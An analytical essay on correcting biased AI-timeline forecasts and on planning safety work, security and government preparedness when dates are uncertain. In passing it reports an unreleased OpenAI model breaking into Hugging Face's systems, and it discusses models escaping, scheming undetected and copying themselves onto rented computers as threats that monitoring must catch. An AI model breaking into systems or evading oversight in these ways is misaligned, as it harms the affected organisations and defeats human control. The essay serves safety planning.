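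A shift calculated from averages is slightly too small when the forecasts vary. Subtracting 0.7 from the log odds lowers a 43% forecast by 16 points but a 10% forecast by only 5, so the average falls by less than it should. The Brier scores Dillon reports imply that the forecasts had a standard deviation of about 20 points. With that much variation, the shift needs to be about −0.8, which turns 60% into about 40%.

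The larger problem is that the set has only 41 outcomes. If they were independent, a range of one standard error either side of the observed 27% would put the corrected forecast between 34% and 51%. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.05, the corrected forecast would be between 26% and 56%.

The analyst should apply only part of the shift, because 41 old and related questions are too little data to justify all of it. Suppose that experience with other sets suggests true shifts of around 0.5 in either direction, and that Dillon's −0.7 has a standard error of 0.6 after allowing for correlation. The standard formula for combining these gives Dillon's estimate a weight of 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.6²), or 0.41. This reduces the shift to −0.29, which changes a 60% forecast to 53%.

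Forecasts of a date or quantity usually need a wider range too. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure of, the true value typically falls outside more than a quarter of the time. Telling them to widen their ranges helps little. Weather forecasters are an exception, because they face similar conditions repeatedly and learn the outcome the next day, which hardly anyone forecasting AI can do.

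They instead suggest starting with the range of outcomes in the comparison set and multiplying its width by √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. If *r* is 0.4, the range for the new case should still be 92% as wide as the range for the whole set. Detailed knowledge of one company's plans therefore narrows the range much less than most people expect.

The analyst should also look for hidden assumptions. Experts often assume normal conditions without saying so, and many AI timelines assume that no government or company deliberately slows development. Suppose the 60% forecast depends on that assumption, and a planner thinks a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening and would reduce the milestone's probability to 10%. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%, before any correction for bias.

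### What tests of statistical recalibration found

With more data, an analyst can fit the intercept and slope described earlier to old forecasts and use the resulting line to correct new ones. Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling. It can move a forecast in the opposite direction from a simple shift. For the timid forecaster from earlier, a shift based on averages would lower a 60% forecast to 49%, while the fitted line, which has a slope of 2, correctly raises it to 69%.

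Metaculus tried Platt scaling on forecasts that AI bots had made in two quarterly tournaments. It improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones, and neither gain appears to be due to chance. Removing a 13-percentage-point error from every forecast would also improve the score by about 0.016.

In another test, on 177 past Metaculus questions, Platt scaling improved a language-model system's score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. But Platt scaling wasn't applied to the crowd's forecasts, and an informal attempt to repeat the result on different questions failed.

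Metaculus has long applied a cruder correction to human forecasts, a weighted aggregate. It beat the plain median on yes-or-no AI questions but not on questions about numbers and dates. The most important test here would fit a correction to AI questions from one period and score it on those from the next, but nobody seems to have published one. Kahneman and Tversky hadn't systematically tested their procedure either, and described it as a suggestion.

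### When a correction makes the forecast worse

A forecaster may have already corrected for the bias. People who read that they expect too much, too soon tend to lower their next forecasts, and an analyst who then applies the old shift corrects for the same bias twice. Two shifts of −0.7 in log-odds turn 60% into 27%. Tetlock compares forecasting to riding a bicycle because correcting one error can lead to the opposite one, and he lists overpredicting and underpredicting change as one such pair of errors.

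Corrections toward past averages also do badly with events that have no precedent. In the autumn of 2025, the median expert gave AI a 20% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Dillon's shift would have lowered that to 11%. AI solved one about a year later. Kahneman and Tversky accepted such errors in general, because a forecaster who tries to predict rare exceptions will also predict many that never happen. These errors matter more for AI, where the exceptions may be the events that people most need to prepare for.

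The worst case is a change of pace after the scored period ends. Suppose the corrected 43% would have been right at AI's 2021 pace of progress, with the same chance of success each month. If progress then becomes twice as fast and the forecaster hasn't allowed for it, the chance rises to about two-thirds, higher than the crowd's original 60%. Progress about 1.6 times as fast as in 2021 is enough to cancel the correction. METR's November estimate for Anthropic, though uncertain, was higher than that.

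Dillon warned that such a speed-up could make many open questions resolve as "yes" at once, so forecasts that looked too optimistic one year could look too cautious the next. The warning applies most to milestones that depend on AI research. Faster research would do much less to bring forward a date that depends on a Californian regulator letting Waymo back on the freeway.

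## How to plan safety work when the dates may be wrong

Correcting a 60% forecast to 43% takes some effort, and many planners should do the same thing at either figure. Whether the correction matters depends on the money and effort that preparing takes and on what planners would lose by being unprepared.

### When a correction changes the decision

Suppose an AI company can prepare for a milestone by tightening its security. Preparing costs *C*, whether or not the milestone arrives by the date. If it does arrive and the company isn't ready, the company loses *L*. With *p* as the probability that the milestone arrives by the date, the average loss from not preparing is *p* × *L*. The company should therefore prepare if

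*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

If preparing costs a company 1 and being unprepared costs it 10, preparing is worthwhile when the probability is above 10%. Without preparation, the company loses 6 on average at a probability of 60% and 4.3 at 43%. Both are far more than 1, so correcting the forecast from 60% to 43% doesn't change the decision. If being unprepared costs only 2, the threshold is 50%. The average loss is then 1.2 at 60% and 0.86 at 43%, so the company would prepare before the correction but not after it.

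Halving the odds, as the correction in the previous section does, only reverses decisions when the original forecast was a little above the threshold:

| Cost of preparing | Loss if unprepared | Threshold | Forecasts for which halving the odds reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 1% to 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 10% to 18% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% to 67% |

It makes sense to estimate the threshold first. A planner with a threshold of 10% and a forecast of 60% can skip the statistics.

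Preparation rarely prevents the whole loss, though. If tighter security would prevent only a fifth of the loss, it saves at most 2 out of 10, and the threshold rises from 10% to 50%. Doubts about whether a safeguard works can therefore matter more than doubts about the date.

The rule is also little help to someone who thinks the loss would be enormous, because nearly every precaution then passes the test and nobody can afford them all. The planner has to rank precautions by how much loss each prevents relative to its cost, and the dates affect that ranking even if they don't change which precautions pass.

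### Work that takes years

The rule assumes that preparations will be finished in time. Slow work may not be, and in that case a higher chance of an early milestone is a reason not to start it.

At the end of 2026, the team from the first section is choosing between a thorough monitoring method that takes three years and a crude one that takes one. Its forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 45% chance by the end of 2029, so the crude method has a 90% chance of being ready before the milestone and the thorough one 55%. If a late method is worthless, the thorough one has to be about 1.6 times as useful as the crude one to be the better choice. That figure falls to 1.3 if the true odds of the milestone are half what the forecaster thinks and rises to 2.2 if they are double, so correcting the forecast could easily change the team's decision.

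In *Broad timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on risks to humanity's future, makes a similar calculation about writing a book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that AI has about a one-in-five chance of transforming the world before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He once thought there was no time for another book, but now thinks that was probably a mistake.

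Decisions about people and money depend on dates too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, considers what to do if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Recruiting high-school and college students is worth much less in the 2027 case, because few of them would be ready to help in time. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are worth the most in that case.

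A funder with savings has to decide when to spend them. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. If its resources grew at that rate from now until the end of 2035, they would be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large. But if the critical period came in 2027, most of the money would probably go unspent, because new projects and staff take time to become useful.

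Security has perhaps the least flexible schedule, because companies can't buy protection against the most capable state hackers at short notice. Anthropic (2026) cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls the highest level of protection "currently not possible" and says that reaching it will probably take help from national security agencies.

### The case for planning around early dates

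In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* what AI companies should do if AI could replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory by 2027. He considered 2027 the median date, but thought that people who expected it later should still give 2027 more than a 10% chance, and that this was enough to require a plan. Under the cost-and-loss rule, a 10% threshold means that the loss from being unprepared is ten times the cost of preparing, a ratio that seems modest for the disasters he had in mind.

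His plan has two minimum requirements. Companies must protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and keep the models from escaping. The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must also not be successfully scheming, meaning pursuing hidden goals without being detected or stopped. He assumed no scientific breakthroughs, no major new laws and no company willing to delay by more than about three months. Under those assumptions, the plan relies mostly on improving existing methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and its actions.

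His path included AI reliably completing eight-hour machine-learning tasks in 2026. The rough estimate for the 80% time horizon suggests that it did so around October, so events have kept close to his schedule.

A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* objected that Hobbhahn assumed governments would not act in time, and so left out work that might make them act. Government involvement can grow suddenly, as it did after the September 2001 terrorist attacks. Hobbhahn agreed that someone should write a plan built around governments.

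Ryan Greenblatt gives a more general argument for planning around early dates in a reply to Ord. He puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thinks work aimed at early dates does more good. If AI comes early, fewer people will have had time to help, the danger will be greater, and today's companies and technology will still be in place, which makes useful work easier to identify. He argues that such work usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early.

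Delaney also argues, in *What timelines to act on*, that a team that prepares for 2028 can make a new plan if nothing has happened by then, while one that prepares for 2040 may have no time to adjust if the milestone comes early. The main exceptions are slow projects, such as building a research community, which nobody can rush at the end. Delaney finds the reasons for acting on early dates somewhat stronger overall and suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster gives the milestone a 30% chance of arriving. For the forecaster in the first section, that date falls in 2029, only a year before the median, but the gap would be much larger for someone whose forecast is spread over many decades.

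### The case for spreading effort

Ord's median forecast is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His 80% range runs from three to 100 years. He argues that informed people disagree so much that nobody should plan for a narrow range of dates.

He favours hedging, which means preparing for early dates more than their probability alone would justify, and thinks governments and universities do too little of it. But he worries that people already working on AI safety may do too much. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs imports, and much stronger public feeling about AI. Plans designed around today's companies and politicians would then lose much of their value.

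Slow projects also have time to grow. When Ord first met the political scientist Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still their best option about half the time once they take AI into account.

One reader of *Broad timelines* disagreed that the field already hedges against early dates. The reader argued that many people study problems other than alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) without asking how anyone could solve them if AI came soon, and that few people work on slowing AI down, which might be the best response in that case. The objection is fair, because the work people do while worried about early dates may not help if AI does arrive that soon.

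Forethought's advice on whether to plan for early or late dates depends on who is doing the work. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if the critical period came around 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because an early transition is more likely to concentrate power among a few people. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the later case would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the earlier case to do equal good. They think experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly achieve that larger cut, because people in those roles can start immediately. Funders probably can't, because projects that absorb large sums take years to build.

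The 30–50% comes from a rough model that relies on many debatable judgements, including how much worse the future would be if China had more influence over it. But the division of labour doesn't depend on that number, because a security engineer at an AI company can do something useful by spring and a high-school student can't, even if they agree on every forecast.

### Acting on what AI can do

A planner can also prepare a response to a capability without predicting when it will arrive. Companies do this with if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that commits to strengthening its security, restricting access and monitoring use if it finds that a model can meaningfully help novices create and use biological or chemical weapons. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes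 tests that trigger such responses as tripwires rather than forecasts.

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model that reaches its "High" threshold, and during development if a model reaches "Critical" while still being developed. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a stricter rule about timing. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it must have the required protections in place before a model reaches the threshold. If it can't, it must restrict the model's release or pause further development, depending on which protection is missing.

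These commitments had some success in 2025. That May, Anthropic switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also released models with extra safeguards. The three companies could neither show that their models were dangerous nor rule it out. They added safeguards anyway, as the cost-and-loss rule recommends when protection is cheap and the possible loss is large, and they didn't need a forecast to do so.

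Companies still need a forecast to decide where to put a tripwire, the capability level at which they start building safeguards. Suppose a company thinks AI will become dangerous at a time horizon of 400 hours, and its safeguards take a year to build. If time horizons double every seven months, as the expert panel's forecast for 2026 implied, they grow 3.3-fold in a year, so the company should start building at about 120 hours. But if they double every 3.6 months, as METR found, AI will go from 120 hours to 400 in about six months, and the safeguards will be about six months late. To finish in time, the company would have to start at about 40 hours.

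### Two companies whose thresholds came too soon

That problem was part of why Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The earlier version implied that Anthropic would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new version dropped that commitment.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explains that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally took the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers by then. He saw no plausible way to achieve that without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much. He thought a pause would do little good, because some competitors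 would see it as an opportunity.

Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the results didn't show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before such studies could finish. Karnofsky also describes enormous pressure to conclude that models were below a threshold, since crossing one could have forced the company to stop.

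The policy had relied on another forecast that turned out wrong. Anthropic had hoped that by the time AI reached the higher thresholds, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that no company could manage alone. Its models approached the thresholds while governments, by its own account, acted slowly. A plan can fail because AI arrives early or because the help it depends on arrives late, and both happened here.

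Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments, though he appreciates the honesty. GovAI also prefers honesty to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Commenting on an earlier last-minute change, Greenblatt had argued that companies shouldn't normally weaken a safety policy just as it starts to apply, because outsiders then have no time to object. Karnofsky also opposed leaving this change until the last moment, but for a different reason: he feared that other AI developers would conclude they could drop such commitments once they became inconvenient.

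OpenAI had a similar surprise in August 2026, when it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily slowed the growth of its training and paused reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding success) for two weeks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety.

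OpenAI also began to rewrite its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that most of the original framework dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI considers it obsolete for models that can hack on their own. The threshold did lead OpenAI to change its plans when a model came near it. But OpenAI was still working out the safeguards for development when its own framework required them to be in place.

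Those safeguards require more computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Running it for a year to guard against an event with a 10% chance of happening is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss greater than the value of two years of the computing it covers. A serious breach could plausibly cause a loss that large, although OpenAI hasn't published such a calculation.

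### Preparations that are useful on many dates

Governments have a harder version of the same problem, because they must be ready for events at companies they don't control. Mengesha and colleagues criticize the usual method of ranking risks by likelihood and preparing for the worst of them. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and Britain prepared for one, but its plans didn't allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19.

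Mengesha and colleagues propose that planning start from what a government must be able to do. For example, officials can ask today who would detect an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers, which agency would be responsible and what legal power would let them shut it down. They can ask these questions without knowing whether such an event would come in 2027 or 2035.

In a pilot, the researchers listed 65 such abilities and rated 13 of them against scenarios involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. They then ranked the abilities under five strategies, from "useful in any future" to "insurance against the very worst". Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every strategy except one, which counted only abilities decisive enough to stop a crisis. Under that strategy,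 shutting down or restricting deployed AI systems ranked first. In most cases, a government could not have used an ability in time without preparing it in advance.

Mengesha and colleagues treat these rankings as tentative, because no more than two raters scored each ability. But planners can use their method even while forecasters disagree. It doesn't entirely remove the need for dates, since a government with a limited budget still has to decide which ability to build first.

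### What false alarms cost

Some precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary even if every forecast is right. Suppose a planner takes ten precautions, each against a different event with a 20% chance of happening. Each precaution costs $1 million and prevents a $10 million loss if the event happens. On average, two of the events happen, so the planner spends $10 million and saves $20 million. The precautions are worth taking as a group, but critics could still call the other eight false alarms.

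False alarms may also make people less willing to listen next time. To include this, let *F* be the value of the trust lost when someone prepares and the milestone doesn't arrive by the date. Preparing now costs *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, and the threshold becomes

*p* > (*C* + *F*)/(*L* + *F*)

If preparation costs 1 and the loss is 10, a false-alarm cost *F* of 2 raises the threshold from 10% to 25%. A forecast of 43% would fall below the threshold only if a false alarm cost nearly six times as much as the preparation.

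Acting too early might do that much harm to someone who publicly names a year or halts a company's work. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic paused alone, before it could persuade others that the risk was high, most people would see the pause as "crying wolf". A company that quietly improves its security has much less to lose, because few people will notice if the improvement came early.

The evidence that missed dates have reduced trust is only anecdotal. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* had become suspicious of technology executives because Musk promised driverless cars every year and a forecast by Amodei had stayed two to three years away for 20 months. Ord expects a similar loss of trust when 2027 ends, because so many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. A reader of his essay feared that the public would conclude that such people are "always wrong". All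 three opinions come from people who follow AI closely, and two are themselves forecasts, so they don't show how voters or officials will react.

It would be a mistake to dismiss forecasts of powerful AI because a 2027 date was missed, since the miss would be only weak evidence about the years after it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines one of the most aggressive forecasts, but its author considers AI of that power plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Progress has been slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, but more than half as fast, so the scenario's milestones could arrive soon after many people have stopped taking such forecasts seriously.

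Forecasters are less likely to lose credibility if they give a range of dates. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That is less memorable than a single year, but it won't look wrong if 2027 ends without transformative AI.

When the possible loss is large, preparing too late is usually a worse mistake than preparing too early. A company can explain a false alarm and try to regain trust, but it can't recover stolen model weights. The clearest warning against preparing late is that a model reached the biosecurity experts' threshold about five years earlier than forecast. But planners should save disruptive public measures, such as long pauses, for cases where the evidence is strong, and take less disruptive ones much earlier.

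### Forecasts that people act on

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people believed it. If companies slow their training in response to a forecast of dangerous hacking ability, the ability will arrive later than forecast, and critics may call the warning hype. OpenAI's two-week pause was too short to move most dates noticeably, but a long slowdown by several companies or governments could move them by years.

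Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It was unclear whether its earlier forecasts allowed for slowdowns. The supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed that there wouldn't be any. If governments slow AI down in 2027 and a milestone misses its date, the new forecasts won't have been wrong, because they apply only if there is no such slowdown.

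Forecasts that assume no intervention are hard to score. Suppose a milestone would arrive by its deadline in 50 of 100 cases if nobody intervened, and a forecaster correctly says 50%. In 20 of those 50 cases, rapid progress alarms governments and they delay the milestone past the deadline. They don't intervene in the other 80. If an analyst drops the 20 delayed cases, the milestone arrives in 30 of the remaining 80, or 37.5%. The forecast then looks 12.5 points too high, even though it was correct. Counting the 20 cases as "no" instead would make it look 20 points too high.

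The right forecast for planning depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to support a slowdown needs to know what would happen without one. Someone deciding whether to start a five-year project should account for the chance that a slowdown gives the project more time. A company setting a deadline for its own security should use the no-slowdown forecast unless it has good reason to expect a slowdown, because it would need the safeguards soonest if nobody slows down.

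Slowing down AI development would take preparation. Cotra wrote in August, on Planned Obsolescence, that the world was "profoundly unprepared" for AI that rapidly improves itself, and welcomed growing efforts to make a deliberate slowdown possible. Governments would first need agreements and ways to check compliance, and negotiating those could take longer than building many of the safeguards that a slowdown is meant to allow time for.
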